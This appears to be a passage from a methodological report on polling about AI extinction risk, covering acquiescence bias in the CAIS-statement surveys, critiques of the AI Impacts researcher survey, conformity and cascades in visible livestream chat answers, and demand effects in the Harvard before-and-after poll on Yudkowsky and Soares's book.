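Researchers often use these formats anyway. Hill and Roberts found that 27 of 28 studies asking about a false or conspiratorial statement used agree/disagree, true/false or yes/no answers. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* also finds that political scientists frequently overlook the problem.

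### The Center for AI Safety sentence

The best-known statement on AI risk that people are asked to agree with comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. In 2023 it published a single sentence, signed by many prominent AI researchers and executives, that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers soon turned the sentence into a survey question, and Kestin and Soares later put it to their Harvard audience.

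*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a survey that Rethink Priorities ran on 2 and 3 June 2023. It covers 2,407 American adults from an online panel, with their answers adjusted to match the national population. Respondents said whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and whether they supported it.

| | Agree or disagree | Support or oppose |
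|---|---|---|
| In favour | 59% | 58% |
| Against | 26% | 22% |
| Neutral | 12% | 18% |

Elsey and Moss randomised which version came first and whether the favourable answers were at the top or the bottom of the list. This balances out order effects but can't reveal acquiescence, because the agreeable answer favoured the sentence in both versions. Someone inclined to say yes would have counted as a supporter in each.

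The survey also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%, while 13% of people said there was no chance. Because these figures differ so much, Elsey and Moss recommend showing the whole distribution. They also warn that people may not fully understand what their percentages imply, and that different wording or answer options could produce very different figures. Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had offered likelihood words instead of percentages, and an estimated 66% of the public called extinction from AI "not at all likely".

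An estimated 68% of the public worried in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all about AI's negative effects, so people who agreed with the sentence were not necessarily anxious.

Agreement doesn't indicate any particular probability either, because the sentence implies several things at once, namely that AI poses some risk of extinction, that people can reduce that risk, that doing so should be a global priority, and that the problem belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could accept all of this, and someone who puts it at 30% could disagree because they think nothing can be done. In the June survey, 59% agreed with the sentence and about half gave a chance of 15% or less, so at least about 9% did both.

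In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers. Of the 342 who disagreed, 36% said that other problems were more important, often naming climate change, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. Some people gave several reasons, so these groups overlap. Smaller numbers said that AI would stay under human control or would bring benefits, and 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction.

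Many who disagreed were therefore objecting to only one part of the sentence. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Some of them might have agreed with a sentence that called for reducing the risk without a comparison. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other priorities mattered more (43% against 28%), so some of their disagreement may reflect concern about climate change rather than a belief that AI is safe.

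The results are easy to misread. One reader thought the study had found that only 23% of people doubt that AI could cause extinction. Rethink Priorities explained that the figure was 23% of those who disagreed with the statement, and that people who agreed with it might also have doubts. In the June survey, about 30% of the public put the chance of extinction between 0% and 4%.

Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the comments of people who agreed, but noticed that many only repeated that AI was a risk. People who tend to agree with any statement would probably write this kind of comment, but so would people who sincerely agreed and were in a hurry. The reasons people gave for disagreeing aren't fully reliable either, since people may have thought of their reasons only after choosing an answer.

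### What a reversed statement would reveal

A split-sample experiment could estimate how much of the 59% is acquiescence. Half the respondents would see the original sentence, and the other half would see its reverse, that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority of this kind. Let *a* be the share of people who agree with anything, and *t* the share of the rest who truly agree with the original. Then:

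- Agreement with the original = a + t(1 − a)
- Agreement with the reverse = a + (1 − t)(1 − a)

The two add up to 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a. Without acquiescence they would add up to 100%, so any excess is *a*.

Suppose 59% agreed with the original, as in June 2023, and a hypothetical 56% agreed with the reverse. The sum is 115%, so *a*, the share who agree regardless of content, is 15%. Subtracting them from the 59% leaves 44% of the sample. The people who respond to the content make up 85% of the sample, so *t* is 44/85, or about 52%, which is close to an even split rather than a 59% majority. With 1,200 people in each half, the margin of error on *t* would be about 2 points.

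The calculation assumes that acquiescence is equally common in both halves, that nobody disagrees with everything, and that the second sentence is the exact opposite of the first. An exact opposite is hard to write when a sentence makes several claims. For example, someone who thinks AI deserves far more attention than pandemics might reject both versions.

The formula also assumes that nobody answers "neutral" or "don't know", but about 15% of the public did in June 2023. If *a* is really 15% but a tenth of the other respondents are neutral, the two agreement figures add up to 2 × 15% + 85% × 90% = 106.5%, and the formula gives an *a* of only 6.5%.

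Hill and Roberts avoided this problem by comparing agreement with the original to disagreement with the reverse. Agreement with the original is *a* + *t*(1 − *a*) and disagreement with the reverse is *t*(1 − *a*), so the gap between them is *a*, however many people are neutral.

The gaps in the rumour experiments give a rough idea of how much acquiescence might affect agreement with the AI sentence. If *a*, the share of people who agree with anything, were 5%, as on the better panel, 54/95, or 57%, of the remaining respondents would truly agree. If *a* were 15%, as in the original data, 52% of the rest would truly agree and 26/85, or 31%, would truly disagree. The two sides would be equal only if *a* were 33%, more than twice the average gap in any of the three surveys that Cruz and colleagues compared. Acquiescence probably inflated the 59% somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain why more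 people agreed than disagreed.

Acquiescence is a bigger problem when few people hold a belief. Suppose 5% of the public truly expect AI to cause human extinction and, as before, 15% agree with anything. A poll asking people whether they agree that it will would find 15% + 5% × 85% ≈ 19% agreement, nearly four times the true figure.

Corrections are also less certain for rare beliefs. Hill and Roberts average the share who agree with a statement and the share who disagree with its reverse, which here gives (19% + 4%) / 2, or about 12%. This is much higher than 5% because their method in effect counts half of the people who agree with any statement as believers. For the AI sentence, where opinion is more evenly divided, the two methods would give almost the same estimate.

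*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research and governance, lists acquiescence and leading questions among the known sources of error. But a search found no split-sample test of acquiescence on a question about extinction from AI, so the size of its effect on those answers is unknown and has to be estimated from experiments about other subjects.

### Does the researcher survey presuppose danger?

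Reversing a statement can't reveal whether a questionnaire as a whole favours one conclusion. Critics have said that the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers does. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions, many of which he thought came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

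Some questions asked participants to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Dietterich pointed out that not all researchers expect this, and argued that almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Asking people to assume something is misleading only if someone reports their answers without mentioning the assumption. The survey's direct questions about extinction did not include this assumption, but raising the possibility may have made it seem worth taking seriously.

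In the same article, Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, argued that it is important to know whether AI researchers are concerned about existential risk. She gives a fuller defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and half the participants considered risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest. The median answer was 5% or 10% for every version of the extinction question. It was also 5% among participants who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

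Much of this defence addresses a different worry, that alarmed researchers were more likely to take part, and it is fairly convincing on that point. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions. Since 85% of the researchers contacted did not take part, that group would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the participants, the median for everyone contacted would be at about the 45th percentile of the participants' answers. AI Impacts reports that the answer at that percentile was still 5%.

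This is a weaker answer to Dietterich. The direct questions all named extinction or something similarly severe, so their similar medians can't show that naming it had no effect. The 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject might even support his criticism, because people with no settled view are the most likely to be influenced by the question's wording.

AI Impacts has better evidence from the question that asked participants to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes. They had plenty of opportunity to be optimistic, and the median probability they gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was still 5%. But this question included the assumption that Dietterich criticised, so the result doesn't fully address his objection either.

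### Describing AI as if it were human

Describing AI in human terms may also influence readers. People who read that an AI system "thinks" or "decides" may imagine a mind with its own motives and more easily believe it could escape human control. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes people's views.

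Between January and May 2026, researchers randomly assigned Americans on an online panel to read one of five packets of articles. Two packets described large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two described recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. For each technology, one packet used human-like language and the other gave the same information without it. For example, the human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet covered catastrophic risks from AI, to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all.

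Before and after reading, participants said who was to blame for harm involving AI, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it would replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 participants.

Hou and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results, here that the language had an effect and that it had none. When they combined the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including loss of control, and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. There was weak evidence of an effect on only one measure, whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

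The 97 people who read the packet of articles about catastrophic risks became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. But even these articles did not clearly change readers' views on loss of control, the measure closest to existential catastrophe. The study may therefore have been poor at detecting changes in that belief, partly because participants rated different statements about it before and after reading.

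Respondents agreed or disagreed with those statements, which expressed concern about AI, so acquiescence probably raised reported concern by about the same amount in every group.

The experiment suggests that, in a short survey, writing that AI "decides" something will probably influence people less than introducing the question with a warning about catastrophe. However, none of the questions asked for a probability of extinction, and longer exposure to language that makes AI sound human might have a larger effect.

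## Conformity when answers are visible

Viewers in a live chat can see one another's answers and may conform to them. Psychologists have studied conformity mostly with line lengths, crime statistics and classroom quizzes.

### Fitting in and learning from others

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguished two reasons for conforming. Under normative influence, people conform to meet others' expectations, perhaps to avoid ridicule. Under informational influence, they treat other people's answers as evidence about the truth. A viewer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% might see a column of 30s and type 30%. The viewer's own estimate has risen if they decided they must have missed something, but it is still 5% if they only wanted to avoid looking foolish.

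Deutsch and Gerard tested these ideas with a task Solomon Asch had recently made famous. A participant says which of three lines matches another in length, after several other people have answered. The others are secretly working for the experimenter, and sometimes they all give the same wrong answer. People judging alone almost never make a mistake. Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students make 36 of these judgments each, and the others were wrong on 24 of them.

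| Condition | Average number of wrong answers copied, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face, answering aloud | 7.1 |
| Behind partitions, answering with a button | 5.9 |
| Behind partitions, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 |
| Face to face, after privately writing down an answer | 1.7 |

People still copied an average of almost six wrong answers when they sat behind partitions, which should have removed most of the pressure to fit in. Some of this was probably informational influence, although many participants didn't realise their answers were anonymous and may still have felt that pressure. Offering groups a prize for accuracy more than doubled the errors. Almost half of the people in those groups mentioned feeling an obligation to the other members, compared with nobody in the groups without a prize. Having people write down their own answer first reduced errors the most.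 Each condition had only 11 to 15 people, so these figures are rough.

Asch's participants gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time when the group did. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated his experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and found a rate of 33%. When they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%, which is also the average across 44 earlier replications.

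Franzen and Mader then asked the same people five political questions, with the rest of the group all saying yes or all saying no. When the others all said trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the others all said no. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. The participants were students among strangers, and the questions were mild ones that they may rarely have considered. They also answered aloud, so some may have changed what they said without changing their minds. But *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* describes a study in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had met a group that unanimously disagreed with them.

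Paying people for accuracy doesn't always reduce conformity. In a 1996 experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, people tried to identify a man they had seen earlier, after hearing two others choose wrongly. A chance of winning $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense if people conform to get information, because someone who badly wants the right answer to a hard question, such as the chance of human extinction, has a good reason to copy others.

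### Why sensible copying makes a bad count

Richardson, Davis and Keil (2025), in *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, give the example of Alice, who has reason to think one restaurant makes better burgers than another but sees Bob and Carol choose the other one. If their choices reflect evidence as good as hers, their two pieces of evidence outweigh her one, and she should follow them. The next person then sees three people at the same restaurant and has even more reason to join them.

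Suppose 400 people choose in turn between answers A and B, each after seeing all earlier choices, and each has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time. People whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own hunch. If the first two choose A, the third should choose A whatever their hunch, so the fourth person learns nothing from that choice. The fourth and everyone after them are then in the same position as the third, and all 400 people choose A on the evidence of only the first two.

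Economists call this an information cascade. The first two people are both wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If they disagree, the next pair effectively starts again. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer in 9/(9 + 49), or about 16%, of cases, whether it has 40 or 40,000 members. If all 400 had voted privately, the majority would almost never be wrong. Yet copying helps the individuals who join a cascade, raising their chance of being right from 70% to about 84%.

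In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt found that when people could see how others had voted, their own votes became more accurate, but majorities were wrong more often. The laboratory groups had 10 to 14 members, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, EUI. In a larger online experiment, groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on hard questions an early wrong majority persisted even after 100 people had answered.

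Observers often fail to allow for the possibility that people who agree have copied one another. Richardson and colleagues review experiments in which participants watched several people guess the main colour of the balls in an urn. The participants trusted a unanimous answer just as much when the guessers had heard one another as when each had guessed alone.

When people give estimates on a scale, they can move part of the way toward each other's answers. Suppose the true value is 20 and two people guess 10 and 50. Their average is 30, which is 10 too high. If they see each other's guesses and both switch to 30, the average stays the same, but the average individual error falls from 20 to 10 because the person who said 50 is now much closer. An observer also loses the warning that their disagreement would have given. In general, the squared error of the average equals the average squared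 error of the individuals minus the variance of their guesses, so individuals can become more accurate without improving the group's average.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students earned money for accuracy and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and nothing on the rest. Seeing other estimates greatly narrowed the spread but didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's average. The students' confidence also rose more than when they saw nothing. Because they answered in separate cubicles and had no reason to please each other, the convergence probably came from informational influence.

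Other researchers dispute how general this result is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier work in which people answered privately, saw statistics or arguments from the group, and became more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed and on who can influence whom. This dispute is about accuracy, but a pollster who wants to know what 400 people think needs 400 separate opinions, which are lost when people copy each other, even if copying makes their estimates more accurate.

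### One early vote

Early answers influence later ones outside the laboratory too. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, worked with a news website where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some new comments a single positive vote and others a negative one. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25%. Readers tended to correct a negative vote, so positive votes had much more influence.

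Herding may be weaker when people can check for themselves. *Culling the herd* (2016) reports an experiment with "likes" on a video-on-demand service and tentatively suggests that ratings are more robust when customers can find out about a film elsewhere. People can't check an estimate of extinction risk in the same way.

### Raised hands and clickers

Teachers have long had the same problem as livestream hosts. They can poll a class by a show of hands or with clickers, which are keypads that record each student's answer privately. Levy, Yardley and Zeckhauser compared the two methods in *Getting an Honest Answer*, using 61 questions and over 1,100 people. Half of each audience answered with clickers, then the other half raised their hands.

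The two halves' results differed by 14 percentage points on average, but with only about 25 people in a typical half, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 10 points. The direction of the differences is a better sign of conformity. On the 54 questions where both halves favoured the same answer, its majority was 6.5 points larger with raised hands. Six of these questions produced a unanimous show of hands, and none produced a unanimous clicker vote. When asked about the American intervention in Libya, 56% of clicker users supported it, but only 25% of the other half raised their hands for it.

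For *Benefits of Electronic Audience Response Systems on Student Participation, Learning, and Emotion*, Stowell and Nelson gave the same psychology lecture to separate groups of about 35 students. One group answered review questions by raising their hands, and another used clickers. On the hardest question, 88% of those who raised a hand were right, compared with 66% of the clicker group. Stowell and Nelson attribute the difference to conformity, and their videotapes show students waiting for other hands to go up.

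Silence could explain much of it, though. On average, only 76% of the students in the hand-raising group answered, while everyone with a clicker did. Suppose that in a class of 100, 66 students vote for the right answer, ten vote for a wrong one, and the other 24 don't vote. Then 87% of the votes are right, even if nobody copied anyone. A public vote can therefore mislead because people change their answers or because some people don't answer.

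### What a live chat combines

A livestream chat combines several features that these experiments mostly studied separately. Answers arrive in sequence, so early posts can influence hundreds of later ones. They appear next to names or usernames, so people have a reason to care how their answers look to others. Regular viewers may recognise each other and see themselves as a group. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian study in which people conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

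The audience also usually knows the questioner's view. Richardson and colleagues asked people to predict how members of an engineering team would vote after a colleague had spoken first. Participants understood that a popular first speaker could lead others to say things they didn't privately believe. In a chat, the speaker has often explained their view for forty minutes before anyone answers, which effectively makes them the first to vote.

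People who don't want to post can stay silent. *Introducing ReChat* describes a study of paid online workers in which only 72% of those recruited agreed to join a text chat, even though they were offered extra money. Those who agreed were more likely to be interested in politics and to post their political views on social media. In the chat, people with more extreme political views wrote more. Livestream viewers aren't paid to post, so the share who post is probably much smaller than 72%.

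This kind of selection can distort an average even if nobody conforms. If 500 people in an audience of 2,000 put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and the other 1,500 put it at 10%, the average is 22.5%. But if half of the worried viewers post their answers and only a tenth of the others do, the chat contains 250 answers of 60% and 150 of 10%, which average about 41%.

### If the first post says 80%

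A simple model shows how much one early answer could matter. Suppose every viewer privately thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is 10%, but the first one posts 80%, perhaps as a joke. Each later viewer posts a number halfway between their private estimate and the average of all the posts so far. The second viewer would therefore post 45%.

- The second person posts ½ × 10% + ½ × 80% = 45%.
- The average is now 62.5%, so the third posts about 36%.
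- The average is now about 54%, so the fourth posts about 32%.

Everyone who has posted since the joke thinks the probability is 10%, but anyone who joins at this point sees answers of 80%, 45%, 36% and 32%, and would naturally conclude that the audience is worried but divided.

| How the answers arrive | Average of the first 10 | Average of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, first post 80% | 35% | 14% |
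| Visible, first post 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Typed privately and released together, one person says 80% | 17% | 10.2% |

In this model, the average's excess over 10% shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of posts, so halving it takes four times as many people. Even the 400th person posts about 12%, so nobody in the chat states their private view. Reporting the median would not solve the problem, because it would be about 13%, compared with exactly 10% if people answered privately.

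The weight of one half is only an assumption. Richardson and colleagues note that people often rely on their own judgment more than they should according to models. If viewers gave the earlier posts a weight of 30%, the first ten answers would average about 25% instead of 35%. But in the *Crowd control* experiments, people gave more weight to others' estimates when these were higher than their own. If that held here, a first post of 80% would raise later answers more than a low first post would reduce them. Findings conflict on how people respond when others' estimates are very far from their own, and some viewers would ignore a post of 80%.

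A fast chat could also weaken the influence of the first post, because it soon scrolls off the screen. If people looked only at the latest post, the sequence would run 80, 45, 27.5, 19, 14, reaching almost 10 by the tenth answer. But the speaker's opinion doesn't scroll away. If the speaker has said 80% and every viewer gives this a weight of one quarter, each viewer posts 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 80% = 27.5%, and the average stays there however many people answer.

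### Releasing the answers together

If everyone answers before seeing any other answer, early answers can't influence later ones. A host can use an anonymous poll that hides its results until it closes, or ask viewers to type a number and press enter only on a signal, a method webinar hosts sometimes call a "chatterfall". In *How can we conduct webinars well?*, Alexander concludes from a discussion among hosts that such exercises can work as a quick poll.

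A chatterfall still attaches a name to each answer, and people may adjust an answer they know others are about to see. Lorenz and colleagues noticed a possible sign of this in students' first estimates, which the students made before seeing anyone else's. These estimates seemed less spread out on questions where the group would later see them. They suggest that students may have felt uneasy about standing out. An anonymous poll removes the names, but neither method removes the speaker's influence or makes silent viewers answer.

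*Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* reports that after people exchanged estimates of what some paintings cost, their estimates for paintings they had not discussed also became more alike, and they became more confident in those estimates. A host who shows the results for extinction before asking about job losses may therefore get less independent answers to the second question.

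### Would people conform about AI?

Searches found no experiments on conformity in answers about AI risk and no studies of probability questions in webinar chat. Researchers have mostly studied who takes part in such chats. For example, *What does the 'chat' tell us about participation and engagement* (Stokoe, Win See Wong and colleagues, 2024) analyses 813 messages from an online medical conference. Kestin and Soares polled their Harvard audience anonymously, so their survey doesn't test the effect of visible answers. The claim that viewers conform when they post a p(doom) is therefore inferred from other tasks.

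The best reason to expect the effect to carry over is that few people have a settled estimate of extinction risk. Deutsch and Gerard's participants made more errors when they had to judge the lines from memory, which made them less certain. But Deutsch and Gerard expected people to learn less from others who seem equally unsure. A viewer who thinks everyone in the chat is guessing has little reason to treat their numbers as evidence, but may still want to fit in.

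Chats also differ from Asch's experiment in ways that should weaken conformity. The other viewers are not in the room, and they rarely all give the same answer. A viewer who sees answers of 10, 50 and 90 percent can give almost any estimate and still be close to someone else's. Regular viewers of a programme about AI risk may also have an estimate they have defended before.

The closest classroom evidence is hard to interpret. Levy and colleagues included 14 non-sensitive questions with no known answer, including forecasts such as whether the stock market would rise by more than 6% a year. They found no statistically significant conformity on these questions, but the estimated effect was 5.6 points, compared with 6.2 for all questions together, so there may have been too few questions to detect it. Forecasts about human extinction are also more sensitive than forecasts about shares.

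In a laboratory task reported in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, people saw others' choices between two urns, made their own, and estimated the chance that they were right. When the evidence implied an 89% chance, their average estimate was 74%. People may therefore respond cautiously to others' choices when they have to give a number. But the urn task has a correct probability and little social meaning, so the result may not apply to estimates of AI catastrophe.

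### When visible answers free people to speak

Visible answers can also make people more honest. Someone who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% may be embarrassed to say so and type 5% if asked first, but may give their real estimate after seeing several people type 20% or 40%. Levy and colleagues similarly suggest that some students may have been willing to show their support on the Libya question once they saw that 40% of the class agreed, even though that was still a minority.

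In such cases, the later answers are closer than the early ones to what people believe. This could happen in either direction, since a viewer who thinks the risk is negligible may be just as reluctant to say so to an audience that came to hear about extinction. Hiding the answers would then seem to make the poll less accurate.

But an anonymous poll also lets people state an unusual view, without showing them a number to move towards. The argument for visible answers is stronger when the aim is conversation, because people who learn that others share their worry or doubts may talk more openly afterwards. They can learn this just as well, though, if the host shows the results after everyone has answered.

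Private answers would also help show which process was at work. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* argues that comparing the same people's public and private answers is likely to be more sensitive than comparing separate groups. Viewers could give an estimate privately, post one in the chat and then answer privately again. Someone who went from 30% to 5% and back to 30% would probably have posted the lower number to fit in. Someone who stayed at 5% may have learned something from the others, or may just have wanted to be consistent.

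The wish to fit in can even protect independent answers, because a group can expect its members to think for themselves. Deutsch and Gerard make this point and warn that without that expectation, consensus is "likely to be an empty achievement". A host who thanks the first person to disagree with the speaker makes it easier for the next person to disagree.

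## Before-and-after numbers from live events

Some organisers poll their audience before and after the speakers and credit any change to the arguments. At the Harvard event in March 2026, the median estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe rose by a reported 20 percentage points in about an hour. Debating series also hold votes before and after, and the side that gained more support wins. Two polls are more informative than one because the first gives a starting point, but answers can change for several reasons besides persuasion.

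### What else could move the average

The average can change because different people answer the second poll. Suppose 100 people answer before a talk, 50 of them saying 20% and 50 saying 60%, for an average of 40%. If 25 of the people who said 20% leave early, the remaining 75 will average about 47%, even if nobody has changed their mind. Organisers can avoid this by matching each person's two answers and leaving out anyone who answered only once.

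The question must also mean the same thing to listeners before and after the talk. A listener might at first take "severe disempowerment" to include mass unemployment, then learn from the talk that the speaker means something much worse. She might then give a lower probability, even though neither the wording nor her expectations about the future have changed.

Answering twice may affect the answers. Some people forget their first number, some think it over, and some repeat it to seem consistent. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six political experiments with 13,163 Americans. They randomly assigned some people to answer the key question both before and after the experimental material, and others to answer it only after. The material had slightly smaller effects on people who answered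 twice, so a first poll may make people change their answers slightly less. But the study measured these effects by comparing versions of the material, so a drift that affected everyone equally would have cancelled out.

A comparison group would show how much estimates drift between polls without the arguments about AI. If estimates rose by 2 points among people who heard a talk on another subject and by 6 among people who heard the talk on AI, the arguments about AI would account for about 4 points. The organisers would have to assign people to the talks at random, as in a split-sample experiment.

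Even then, the two groups might guess differently about what the organisers hoped to find. A change in answers caused by such guesses is called a demand effect.

### Orne's good subjects

The idea comes from Orne (1962), *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, which describes how far people will go to help a researcher. When Orne asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically asked "Why?", while others whom he first asked to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?" He also gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, to see when they would refuse to continue. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the volunteers did.

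Orne argued that most volunteers want the study to succeed and to be "good subjects". They look for clues to its purpose and, largely without realising it, behave in ways that support the hypothesis. He called these clues demand characteristics. One of the clearest is a test that people take twice with something in between, because "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

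Orne had people sit alone for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. Some signed release forms and had a red panic button, as if the experiment might be dangerous. Ten others had no button and believed they were the control group in a study of sensory deprivation. Everyone took the same tests before and after. On 13 of 14 measures, the people with the panic button showed more of the supposed effects of sensory deprivation, although neither group had been deprived.

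Later researchers have mostly found weaker effects. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political experiments online with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. This made no detectable difference to the results, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis did not consistently change them. One explanation, discussed in *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), is that online respondents are too inattentive to notice what a researcher wants. Lecture audiences also have plenty of personal contact with researchers, which online surveys lack. Mummolo and Peterson point out that laboratory participants pick up most of their cues from such contact.

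*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 52 studies that deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, though results varied widely. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth used similar cues to estimate how far experimenter demand could distort 11 standard tasks, and their bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude from the evidence so far that the problem is limited and that good design is normally enough to address it.

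These effects are small compared with those in many experiments, but the changes at live events are small too. If an audience's estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, effects of 0.13 and 0.21 standard deviations are about 4 and 6 points. At Harvard, the mean estimate rose by 6.4 points.

### The Harvard survey

The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. It consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, and 13 minutes of audience questions. The first poll had 129 respondents and the second had 113. Kestin and Soares based their main analysis on the 89 people whose answers to the two polls they could match.

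| Measure (89 people) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of catastrophe | 40–60% range | 60–80% range |
| Mean estimate, using the midpoints of the ranges | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Share putting the chance at 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Mean confidence in the estimate, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

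Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Chance is a poor explanation, because such a lopsided split would almost never have occurred if moves up and down had been equally likely. But a demand effect would also have pushed answers mostly upwards.

The median suggests a much larger change than the mean does. The median can only jump from one range to another, and one person near the middle going from 59% to 61% can be enough to move it. Changes within a range don't show up, so someone who went from 41% to 59% would count as unmoved.

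Kestin and Soares's abstract, which a Harvard website repeats, gives the median after the event as 70%. That figure is the midpoint of the 60–80% range, which audience members could choose, though they couldn't choose 70% itself. "Between 60% and 80%" would have been more accurate, and would have discouraged readers from treating the change in the median as exactly 20 points.

The question also assumes that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, so a listener could give a higher answer while thinking catastrophe less likely overall. Suppose he initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if companies are unimpeded and 10% if governments intervene, and the chance of intervention at 20%. His overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. The talk then raises his first figure to 70% and his estimate of the chance of intervention to 60%. His overall estimate falls to 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%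 = 34%, but the survey would record only the 20-point rise in the first figure.

Agreement with the priority statement rose from 93% to 96%, or two more people out of 89. It had little room to rise, so the change in strong agreement is more informative. About 11 more people strongly agreed after the event than before it.

### Newcomers and experts

People who had known less about the subject moved further.

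| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The table omits the only person who had heard nothing about the arguments, whose estimate also rose. The four groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could better engage with the counterarguments, but they call this tentative because only two experts changed their answers.

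Persuasion would produce this pattern, because arguments have more effect on people who haven't heard them. But a demand effect could produce it too, since people without a settled estimate can more easily shift their answers to suit the occasion. The grouping is also questionable, because the organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event. By then, people who had just learned a lot might decide they had known little, while those who had heard nothing surprising might say they had known a great deal.

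The rise in confidence is similarly ambiguous. Confidence rose for 31 people and fell for 7, with the largest average increase among people who had known only a little. People whose confidence rose also tended to raise their estimates, with a modest correlation of 0.29, and Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that beliefs really changed. But an hour on any unfamiliar subject might make people more confident in their answers, whether or not those answers became more accurate.

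### How far to trust the Harvard result

Much of the design was better than at most live events. The poll matched each person's before and after answers, so people who left early or arrived late could not create a false change. It was also anonymous, which reduced the pressure to conform. Kestin had collected counterarguments from colleagues and people in AI safety, and he put them to Soares on stage. One was that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares also discuss most of the survey's weaknesses, including its self-selected audience and the social pressure to report a higher estimate after such a talk.

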